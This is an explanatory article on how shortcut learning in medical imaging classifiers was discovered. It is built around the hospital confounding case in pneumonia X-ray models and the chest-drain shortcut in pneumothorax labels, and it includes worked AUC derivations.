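# How shortcuts in medical imaging models were discovered

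## What is a shortcut, and what counts as discovering one?

A medical image classifier takes a chest X-ray, a skin photograph or a scan and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Some classifiers perform well by responding to something unrelated to the disease, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray or a surgeon's ink on the skin, because that cue happened to accompany the disease in the training images. Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut. The model uses it because it predicts the label in the training data, but it is not a sign of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several documented cases, including the site of a chest X-ray, the make of an MRI scanner, skin markings, chest drains and the letters that tell left from right on an X-ray. Classifiers can also use cues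 that people cannot see.

A shortcut can stay hidden for a long time, because the usual way of testing a model leaves the cue in place.

### How developers train and score a classifier

Developers start with a large collection of images and a label for each, "disease" or "no disease". The labels are often second-hand. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, uses labels that software extracted from written reports, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026). The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers called weights. It produces a score for each training image. The training algorithm compares the score with the label, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and goes through the whole collection many times. *Artificial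 intelligence research in radiation oncology* (Hoebers, Wee and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual division of the data into one portion for training, another for tuning settings such as how fast the weights change, and a last portion that developers hold back for the final test.

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a model's score into a decision. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance over all thresholds. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, explain it as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing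 gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

An internal test uses unseen images from the same source as the training images. An external test uses images from a hospital or dataset that supplied no training images. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also counts tests on later patients at the same hospital as external, but these would miss a shortcut based on a marker that the hospital uses every year, so the stricter definition is more useful for studying shortcuts. Only a minority of medical AI systems get any kind of external test, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

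### Why an internal test misses a shortcut

The training procedure doesn't specify which part of a picture matters. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes swapped positions, its accuracy fell to chance. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separated stars from moons in the training pictures, so testing on pictures with the same arrangement can't show which of these rules the network learned.

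Networks often learn the unintended rule even when the right one is available. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives two of the reasons: the cue may be easier to learn than the real feature, or it may be less noisy. A metal marker, for example, looks much more consistent from one X-ray to the next than early pneumonia does.

In an invented example, Hospital A supplies 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy training images. Technicians on one ward, where most of the sick patients are, place a small metal marker next to the patient before each X-ray. The marker therefore appears on 90% of the diseased images and 10% of the healthy ones. Hospital B uses markers on half of its patients, regardless of illness. Suppose the model has learned a single rule, "marker means disease".

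| Images | Diseased: with / without marker | Healthy: with / without marker | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, Hospital A | 900 / 100 | 100 / 900 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Internal test, Hospital A | 180 / 20 | 20 / 180 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| External test, Hospital B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

The internal test doesn't reveal the shortcut, because the marker is correlated with the disease there just as it was in training. A model that relies on the marker can even do worse than guessing if the correlation reverses between training and test, a case that Müller and Berens (2026) diagram in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. For example, if Hospital B put markers on 10% of its diseased patients and 90% of its healthy ones, the marker rule would have an AUC of 0.10.

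Real models seldom rely on one rule, so the example is more realistic if the images also show a genuine but weak sign of disease. Suppose this sign is visible in 70% of diseased and 30% of healthy patients at both hospitals, and is unrelated to the marker within each group. A model that used only this sign would have an AUC of 0.70 at both hospitals. A model that weighted both cues by how well they predicted disease in the training data would reach 0.94 at Hospital A and fall to 0.60 at Hospital B. The model with the shortcut therefore looks far better than the other on the internal test but does worse at the new hospital. It still does better than chance there, and a partial fall like this is harder to interpret than a collapse.

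The ward in this example is a confounder, a factor linked both to the image's appearance and to how common the disease is. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the cue itself, which here is the marker. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends against this. The distinction matters because a hospital can remove the marker, but the ward's patients will still be more likely to have the disease, and their X-rays may still look different in other ways.

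### Present, readable, used

People often confuse three facts about a cue such as a marker in the image. First, the marker may be present in the images and correlate with the label. Geirhos and colleagues call this a "shortcut opportunity", and it is a property of the data alone. Second, the network's internal features may carry enough information to distinguish marked images from unmarked ones. Third, the network's diagnosis may depend on the marker, so that removing the marker changes the score, and only this dependence makes the cue a shortcut.

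To check whether an image reveals attributes such as hospital, scanner or race, researchers train a model to predict them from the image, a method called attribute prediction. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* describes a version that starts with a trained disease model, freezes the part that extracts features, and retrains the rest to predict an attribute such as the patient's race. Successful prediction proves that the information is present, but not that the disease model uses it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it remained unclear how to establish such use.

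Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, measured how wide the gap can be. They trained models to detect effusion, fluid around the lungs, on two versions of one X-ray collection. In one version diseased patients were about 11 years older than healthy ones; in the other the ages matched. The team then compared models from which age was about equally readable, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Models from the age-matched data differed by 1.6% in performance per decade of patient age. For models from the skewed data the figure was 47%. The same amount of readable age thus went with almost no effect in one set of models and a very large one in the other. (Brown and colleagues define a shortcut more narrowly than most, as an effect of a patient attribute that makes error rates uneven without much improving performance,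 so theirs is a test of fairness first.)

The newest evidence also suggests that a model can encode a patient characteristic without relying on it much to predict disease. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* examined six large general-purpose X-ray models and found that the patient's sex was readable with an AUC of 0.942 but contributed less than 0.001, on average, to the prediction of disease findings.

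### Shortcuts that fail elsewhere and shortcuts that travel

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails on different data. This definition is too narrow for medicine. If technicians in every hospital put the marker on ward patients, the marker rule would score 0.90 at Hospital B too, still without detecting disease.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations created by how the data were gathered from those that exist in the world. Hospital A's marker is an example of the first kind. A chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, is an example of the second, because it appears with that diagnosis wherever doctors treat it the same way. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, raise the same problem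 with patient sex. Networks can also recognise sex from X-rays taken at new hospitals, so if men and women have the disease at different rates, a good result there may come partly from sex rather than from anything in the lungs.

A steady AUC at a new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcut. A shortcut that works across hospitals still harms the diseased patients who lack the cue. At every hospital in the invented example, the marker rule misses all of the 10% of diseased patients who have no marker. When the cue is a drain, the patients harmed are those who have not been treated yet.

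### Four stages of discovery

"Discovering" a shortcut can refer to four achievements, which may come years apart and from different teams. Suspicion means having grounds to think something is wrong. Demonstration means having evidence that the model uses a cue other than the disease, even if the cue is still unknown. Naming means identifying the cue. Confirmation means showing that changing the cue changes the model's output.

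A fall in AUC at Hospital B is usually only enough to raise the suspicion of a shortcut, because different patients or a different way of assigning labels can also lower AUC. Such falls are common. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review in which most models did worse on external data and almost a quarter lost more than 0.10. If the model still found disease in X-rays with the lungs and heart blacked out, that would demonstrate a shortcut, but the cue might still be unknown. Somebody would then have to notice the marker. If pasting it onto healthy images raised the model's scores, that would confirm that the marker was the cue.

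DeGrave and colleagues present all four in order. They first describe how earlier teams had assembled their data, then show that performance fell on external images and rule out other explanations for the drop. Next, they use heat maps and generated images to identify particular cues, and finally they swap markers between X-rays.

### The candidate methods

An external test needs only a finished model and another hospital's labelled images. Data inspection means looking at the images, labels and records without using the model's explanations, and it can begin before a model exists. A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a model's output, by some chosen measure. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts must go through large sets of these maps to identify a shortcut. A counterfactual image is a generated version of an image, changed as little as possible to make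 the model change its answer. The investigator compares it with the original.

Other methods alter the image directly. Experimenters cover a region, as in *Mask of Truth*, or add or remove a suspected cue by hand. Attribute prediction tests only whether information about an attribute is readable. Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing trains many versions of a model that encode an attribute more or less strongly, then checks whether the pattern of errors changes with the strength of that encoding. Clustering programs group heat maps or model outputs, which may reveal a shortcut that nobody had suspected.

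Experimenters grade such methods using planted shortcuts, which are artificial cues they add to training images so that they know what a method should detect. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) distinguish localised shortcuts, confined to one area, from diffuse ones spread through the whole image. The choice of cue matters because a heat map can highlight a coloured square, but it is much less clear what it should highlight when the cue is faint noise in every pixel.

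### Who gets the credit?

A method deserves credit for finding a shortcut if the shortcut would not have been found without it. A striking picture is not enough, because a method can produce one for a shortcut that everybody already knew about. Suppose a radiologist looks through twenty of Hospital A's images, sees the marker on nearly all the diseased ones, and asks a colleague for heat maps, which highlight the marker. The heat maps help to show that the model uses the marker, but the radiologist had already found it. If the colleague had made the maps first, and the radiologist had looked at that corner only because they highlighted it, the maps would deserve the credit for naming the shortcut.

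Published papers rarely make clear which of these happened. They tend to present results in the order that makes the clearest argument, and authors seldom state what they noticed first. DeGrave and colleagues give a small clue to the order when they write that they had initially expected fewer misleading correlations in data from a single region; their results contradicted this. More often the order is ambiguous, as it is in the paper by Pedersen and colleagues, who looked for signs of shortcuts in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and the text of reports. They describe their inspection of the images at the end of the paper. Three of the five images they single out showed a drain although the label read "no drain", and another was an X-ray of a skull in a chest collection. Their abstract introduces this inspection with "finally", which could mean that they looked at the images last or that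 they wrote up the inspection last.

Failed searches for shortcuts are documented even less. A team that studies heat maps and learns nothing has little reason to publish, so the literature probably makes most methods look more effective than they were. *Mask of Truth* is an exception, reporting that comparing AUCs gave no sign of a shortcut for glaucoma, an eye disease. For other papers, the order of events has to be inferred from indirect evidence, such as publication dates and passing remarks that a finding was surprising. Methods that require the investigator to name a suspected shortcut in advance can be ruled out as the source of the suspicion.

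## How was the hospital shortcut in pneumonia X-ray models found?

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found one of the best-known shortcuts in medical imaging while studying whether a pneumonia model trained at one hospital would work at another. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they rebuilt CheXNet, a network that Rajpurkar and colleagues had trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and tested versions of it on 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. A version trained on combined X-rays from two of the hospitals relied partly on recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. The main evidence was numerical, and most of it didn't depend on anyone seeing a cue, though later accounts tend to feature a real metal marker in the corner of the image.

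### Three hospitals, three rates of pneumonia

The X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the Indiana University Network for Patient Care, and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose images make up the ChestX-ray14 collection.

| | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 42,396 | 112,120 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 12,904 | 30,805 | 3,683 |
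| Mean age | 63.2 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 14,515 (34.2%) | 1,353 (1.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |
| Source of the labels | software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports | software with handwritten rules | human curators |

Pneumonia was about 28 times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the NIH ones. Zech and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were taken at the bedside with portable machines because the patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also used a broader definition of pneumonia, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned the disease as a possibility. Part of the gap therefore came from labelling rather than illness, but a model can use either kind of difference as a shortcut.

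The team trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They reserved 20% of the patients at these two hospitals for internal tests and all the Indiana images for external tests.

### A model that did better on the mixture than on either part

The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows.

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Joint NIH and Mount Sinai test | Indiana test |
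|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of five comparisons, the model's external result was significantly worse than its internal one. Each single-hospital model did worse on the other hospital's images, and the pooled model fell from 0.931 on its internal test to 0.815 at Indiana. The two single-hospital models also scored slightly lower at Indiana. Those drops weren't significant, but with only 39 pneumonia cases there, the test could easily have missed a real one. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

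These drops only raise suspicion, because the Indiana patients were younger and less ill than Mount Sinai's and were labelled by a different method. The bottom row of the table gives a better clue. The pooled model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on NIH's, but 0.931 on the two sets combined. Pooling had not made the model better at separating sick from healthy patients within a hospital. Compared with the models trained on a single hospital's images, it scored 0.003 higher at Mount Sinai and 0.017 lower at NIH. The increase to 0.931 therefore came from comparing patients at one hospital with patients at the other.

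Zech and colleagues imagined a screening programme and set the threshold separately for each test set so that the pooled model caught 95% of pneumonia cases. The model then cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia on the joint test, 45% at Mount Sinai alone, and 23% at both NIH and Indiana. A hospital that bought the system because of the joint test result would have expected it to clear about three times as many of these patients as it did at NIH or Indiana.

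The pooled model scored 0.815 at Indiana, the highest of the three models, though the intervals overlap widely. These results therefore don't show that pooling made the model worse there. The hospital shortcut did inflate its internal test score, which was 0.931.

### Why sorting by hospital alone gives 0.861

Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that scored each X-ray without using the image, based on how common pneumonia was in its hospital's training data. Every Mount Sinai X-ray therefore got the same high score, and every NIH X-ray got the same low one. The rule had an AUC of 0.861 on the joint test.

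The figure can be derived by going through the possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy X-ray, with ties counting as half. Call *a* the share of the pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and *b* the share of the X-rays without pneumonia that come from NIH. If the diseased X-ray is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, the rule ranks them correctly, which happens in *ab* of all pairs. If both come from the same hospital, they tie. If the diseased one is from NIH and the healthy one from Mount Sinai, the rule gets the order wrong. Adding up the wins and half the ties gives

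AUC = *ab* + ½[*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*] = (*a* + *b*) / 2.

So for two hospitals the AUC is just the average of the two shares.

The joint test set held 8,388 X-rays from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. The number of pneumonia cases among them was not published, but it can be estimated. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the disease rate. Mount Sinai's published accuracy of 0.617, sensitivity of 0.950 and specificity of 0.432 therefore imply a rate of about 35.7%, or 3,000 cases. NIH's overall rate of 1.2% would add about 265, for a total of 3,265. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91.9% of the X-rays with pneumonia, while NIH supplied 21,797 of the 27,185 without it, or 80.2%. The average of 91.9% and 80.2% is 0.860, which matches the published 0.861 to within rounding.

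| Diseased X-ray from | Healthy X-ray from | Share of all pairs | Score for sorting by hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.7% | 1 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.2% | ½ |
| NIH | NIH | 6.5% | ½ |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.6% | 0 |

The same breakdown helps to explain the pooled model's 0.931, although Zech and colleagues stop at 0.861. Suppose a model sorted the X-rays perfectly by hospital and then ranked the patients within each hospital as well as the pooled model did. The two 0.5 values in the table would become 0.805 and 0.733, and the total would be 0.737 + 0.147 + 0.048, or almost exactly 0.931.

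Other combinations of correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs could produce the same total, so this doesn't prove that the pooled model put every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, but the model did rank about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. The same subtraction gives about 89% for the model trained only at Mount Sinai and 79% for the one trained only at NIH, and neither of those could have learned how the two hospitals' images differ. Mount Sinai's pneumonia patients must therefore have looked sicker than NIH's healthy patients in ways that a single-hospital model could also detect, whether from their lungs or from something else, such as age. Sorting by hospital explains the remaining increase to 98% well, but not the whole score.

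### Reading the hospital from the image

The pooled model could sort by hospital only if the hospital was recognisable from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, an example of attribute prediction. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%), but was somewhat less accurate for Indiana, at 737 of 771. When the researchers plotted the main ways in which the image features varied, the hospital accounted for more of the variation than pneumonia did.

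They then repeated the test within Mount Sinai, where a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so they warn that even a model built for use in one hospital can be confounded in this way.

Knowing the department would have helped the network very little, although the warning is fair in principle. The wards supplied 28,841 of the portable X-rays and the emergency department only 2,235, so by the formula above, sorting by department would give an AUC of about 0.51. The 99.95% and 99.98% figures likewise show only that a network could identify the hospital, not how much it gained from doing so.

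### Changing only the link between hospital and disease

The strongest evidence that the models used the hospital shortcut came from an experiment in which the researchers varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals, from nearly all at Mount Sinai to nearly all at NIH. The researchers trained a model on each cohort, then tested it on held-out images with the same split and on the Indiana images. The detailed results first appeared in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, a preprint that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues posted in July 2018. The column for sorting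 by hospital alone applies the formula above to the pneumonia rates the researchers set for each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Sorting by hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

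When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well at Indiana as on its internal test. As the difference between the rates grew, the internal AUC rose from 0.739 to 0.899, while the Indiana AUC fell from 0.732 to 0.641.

Internal scores rose when Mount Sinai had the extra cases, and also when NIH had them (the bottom two rows), so knowing the hospital must have helped the model. If scores had risen only when Mount Sinai had the extra cases, the reason could have been that its patients were sicker and their pneumonia easier to see. The gain was larger when Mount Sinai had the extra cases, which fits the earlier sign that its patients did look sicker as well.

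The evidence for the fall at Indiana is weaker. All five external results rest on the same 39 pneumonia cases, and the intervals for the lowest and highest scores, 0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819, overlap. The authors tested whether each model did worse at Indiana than internally, and the four unbalanced ones did. They report no test of whether the unbalanced models did worse at Indiana than the balanced one, although all four scored lower. The rise on the internal tests is beyond reasonable doubt, and that rise shows that the models used the hospital as a cue.

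### What the heat maps picked out

The experiment couldn't show how the models recognised the hospital, so the researchers used heat maps. They divided each X-ray into a grid of 49 regions and calculated how strongly each region indicated a given hospital. On individual NIH images, the maps highlighted a small metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. These tokens often looked different between hospitals.

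Two details weaken the case that the token was the shortcut. First, the maps came from the network trained to identify hospitals, so they show which parts of an image revealed the hospital, not which parts the pneumonia model responded to. Second, many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions in each image individually identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and the count ranged from 21 to 49. Because so many regions indicated NIH, the token stood out on the map only after the researchers subtracted the average. They concluded that the network didn't need the token and could be relying on subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images.

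That conclusion is probably right, though the grid makes the evidence for it look slightly stronger than it is. These networks combine neighbouring pixels, so each region's score also depends on the surrounding parts of the image, and a token in one corner can affect the scores of regions that don't contain it. Covering the tokens and running the classifier again would have settled the question, but the paper describes no such test.

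The token has nevertheless become the best-known detail of the case. Geirhos and colleagues use it to illustrate how the model recognised hospitals, and add that the model managed a reasonable prediction "without learning much about pneumonia at all". That second claim goes too far, because the pooled model scored 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients, where knowing the hospital was useless, and 0.815 at Indiana, a hospital it had never seen. Other shortcuts may explain some of that performance, but the results don't support the idea that the model had learned only to recognise hospitals.

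### The word PORTABLE

Zech published a second set of heat maps in a 2018 blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* These maps came from a disease model trained only on NIH images, so they relate more directly to diagnosis than the maps in the paper and show cues within a single hospital system. On an X-ray of a patient with an enlarged heart, the map highlighted the heart, but also the word PORTABLE printed on the image and the letter L of the side marker. On another X-ray, from a fixed scanner, the heart again counted towards the diagnosis, but the area around the side marker counted against it. Zech interpreted this as the model adjusting its estimate up or down according to the type of scanner.

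The pneumonia maps looked worse. The model gave one patient a 5% chance of pneumonia, higher than it gave for 97.5% of the images in the collection. The average rate there was 1.2%. The suspicious area was in the lower right lung, but the map showed that parts of that area lowered the score and the bottom edges of the picture raised it. In another X-ray, the visible sign of pneumonia in the upper right lung strongly lowered the score, while the edges, the side markers and the word PORTABLE raised it. Zech suggested that the model relied on such cues more for pneumonia than for an enlarged heart because pneumonia is harder to see.

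The maps make it plausible that the model recognises portable X-rays, which are used for sicker patients, and raises its estimate without finding anything in the lungs. The NIH collection doesn't record which X-rays were portable, so Zech couldn't test this hypothesis by measuring how much more common pneumonia was among them, or by checking whether the model scored them higher when the patients were otherwise similar. A few chosen examples also can't show how often the pattern occurs. Even if the hypothesis is right, the printed word may matter less than other signs of a portable machine, such as the framing of the picture.

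Mount Sinai did record whether an X-ray was portable for 39,574 of its 42,396 images. The team used these records to compare portable X-rays from the wards with portable X-rays from the emergency department, but did not report comparing portable X-rays with fixed ones. The Los Angeles Times nonetheless reported in 2020 that researchers had realised the Mount Sinai system "merely learned" to tell the hospital's portable X-rays from those taken in the radiology department. The story conflated the hypothesis about portable machines with the finding about departments, which came only from portable X-rays.

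### Who or what found it?

The team suspected a problem before it ran any experiments. Oermann, the study's senior author, told Ridley in *How well does imaging AI perform in the real world?* that his team had noticed the many studies of chest X-ray classifiers and suspected that the results were too optimistic, because "the bulk of noise in medical datasets is nonrandom". He gave acquisition protocols and patient positioning as examples. Oermann was speaking after publication, and people remember their hunches more favorably once they have proved right. But his account fits the study's design, which would make little sense unless the team had doubted that the models would transfer. By his account, the discovery began with people who knew how hospitals produce images, and their general doubt became specific after the external tests.

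The paper states that the researchers had no analysis plan fixed in advance, and that they planned the work on identifying hospitals and departments after seeing how the pneumonia models performed across sites. They added the sorting rule, with its AUC of 0.861, later still, "after external review". The July preprint includes the same remark, so they added the rule at least four months before the journal published the paper. The rule is now one of the most quoted parts of the study. It needs no images or neural network, only the disease rates already in the table of patients. It shows how much a model could gain from information about the hospital, and the results from the five cohorts show that models did gain from it.

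It is harder to say what identified the shortcut, because it was identified at two levels. The researchers hypothesized that the model was using the hospital, as they say when introducing the cohort experiment, and no method suggested this to them. Heat maps plausibly led them to the metal tokens, though they write only that they "noted" the tokens, and a radiologist would hardly need a heat map to know that side markers exist. The evidence that the maps helped is stronger for the PORTABLE labels. The July preprint doesn't raise the possibility that a pneumonia model might score portable X-rays higher, but Zech's blog post, which refers to the preprint as recent, and the journal article that November both do. The dates suggest that the maps prompted the idea, but don't prove it.

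The cues that distinguished Mount Sinai's departments "only became apparent to us after manual image review", the team wrote. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images the hospital's archive stored with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and with distinctive text. Yet the team had already gone through 490 Mount Sinai X-rays by hand to sort frontal views from side views. If they picked those at random, about twenty would have come from the emergency department. The team seems to have noticed the difference only after a network had separated the departments perfectly and somebody wanted to know how.

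The 2018 work did not confirm the shortcut, because its cohort experiment changed the training data but not the images. The closest thing to confirmation came from *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), which studied a related cue, the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the chest. The beam usually runs from front to back when the patient is in bed. The paper describes a pneumonia model trained so that its output carried no information about this direction. This model did better at an outside hospital than a standard model, which suggests that the standard model had been using the beam's direction, or something correlated with it, in a way that didn't transfer.

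## What did radiologists find by looking at the images?

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist working on a doctorate in medical AI, published a review of ChestX-ray14 on her blog in December 2017. She had compared the images with their labels, which requires medical training that many teams using the collection lacked. Most of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, showed a patient who already had a chest drain to treat it. A model could score well on these images by recognising the drain, one of the best-documented shortcuts in medical imaging, but it would then do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

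### Checking the labels against the pictures

*Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting*, an article in a radiology journal, reprints a sheet of X-rays from the blog, all labeled as atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. Oakden-Rayner had drawn red boxes around the X-rays with wrong labels and orange boxes around those with doubtful ones. She also trained a network to find cloudy areas in the lungs, and it reached an AUC of about 0.7. But when she looked at how it had sorted the images, the "opacity" group contained almost no cloudy lungs, and the "no opacity" group included many severely abnormal ones. The test labels had the same errors as the training labels, so reproducing those errors raised the network's score.

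She developed the review into a paper, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), and later reprinted it in her thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021). For the paper, she first browsed about 100 random images from each class to learn what they contained. She then judged a separate 50 from each class, asking only whether the image showed the finding in its label. She did this under two rules, a lenient one that accepted anything that could plausibly be the finding and a stricter one closer to normal clinical practice. The table gives the share of labels she judged correct for some of the classes, beside the estimates from the collection's creators.

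| Label | Correct, lenient rule | Correct, clinical rule | Creators' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | none given |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

The creators had tested their report-reading software on a different collection. Even if the software read every report perfectly, some labels would still be wrong, because radiologists leave out findings that the referring doctor already knows about and sometimes write only that nothing has changed. The software also confused the lung disease emphysema with air trapped under the skin, which is also called emphysema. Of the images labelled "emphysema", 86% showed the trapped air and not the lung disease.

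### Four in five had a drain

The pneumothorax labels were among the most accurate, so checking the labels alone would not have revealed a problem. But 80% of the cases had chest drains. Often the lung no longer looked collapsed, probably because the treatment had worked, and the drain was the only visible sign that there had been a pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner asked what a model could learn from such labels "other than the appearance of chest tubes".

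The way the collection was built may help explain the high figure. Patients with more than ten X-rays supplied 45% of the images, and Oakden-Rayner suggests that many of these patients were in intensive care and had a new X-ray every day. A patient with a drain could therefore contribute many images taken with the drain in place but perhaps only one from before it was inserted.

The labels were also less reliable for patients without a drain, with only 60% correct. If 80% of the 50 images she judged had drains, the 60% figure is based on about ten images, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 31% to 83%.

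### The model's scores with and without a drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compared how well a model detected pneumothorax in cases with and without chest drains. The model was a copy of CheXNet that Zech had trained on ChestX-ray14. The paper uses "hidden stratification" to mean unrecognised subgroups within a class, which can conceal poor performance behind a good average. Oakden-Rayner labelled each pneumothorax case in the test set "chest drain" or "no chest drain". The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The 2020 conference version adds that, at a threshold that clears half of the patients without a pneumothorax, the model missed 1% of the cases with drains and 15% of those without.

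Some of the other numbers in the paper may not come from the model or its test set. The paper reports that 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, and gives positive predictive values (the share of positive results that are correct) of 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. All three figures also appear in the earlier image review, where the 90% and 60% describe the accuracy of the labels. The AUCs also suggest that fewer than 80% of the cases had drains. If the team compared both groups with the same X-rays of patients without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC must be the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by their size. A share of 80% would give 0.91, but the published AUC is 0.87, which requires a share of about 60%.

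### Bad labels could produce the same gap

The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 could have two causes other than the model using the drain, though people often cite it as proof that the model did. Untreated pneumothoraces can be small enough for radiologists to miss, so they may be harder to detect. And if many of the "no drain" cases didn't have a pneumothorax, correctly giving them low scores would have lowered the model's measured performance.

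The second effect could be large. Suppose 60% of the labels in the "no drain" group were right, as in the image review, and the model scored the mislabelled X-rays like any others without a pneumothorax. Comparing those with healthy patients would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC for the real cases, *x*, then follows from

0.6*x* + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

which gives *x* = 0.95. In the group with drains, the review's figures imply that about 39 of 40 labels were right, and the same correction gives 0.95 there too. On these assumptions, label errors alone would explain the whole gap.

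The assumptions may favour the model too much. The 60% comes from very few images, and the mislabelled X-rays probably looked suspicious enough to score somewhat above average. If their AUC was 0.7, *x* would be only 0.82, which leaves much of the gap unexplained. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the better labels in the drain group to contribute to the difference. The measurement shows that the headline AUC was a poor guide to performance on untreated patients, and it makes the shortcut likely. Demonstrating the shortcut would take a test on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, or on images from which someone had erased the drain.

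### Listing, auditing and clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding hidden subgroups. In "schema completion", an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels them in the test data. In "error auditing", an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. In "algorithmic measurement", a program does the grouping, though a person still has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

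Listing subgroups in advance worked well where radiologists already knew which cases were difficult. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Another model sorted X-rays of the arm and shoulder into normal and abnormal, with an AUC of 0.91. Its AUC was 0.76 for worn joints and 0.98 for metal implants, which are easy to see. However, a list can't include a subgroup that its author hasn't thought of.

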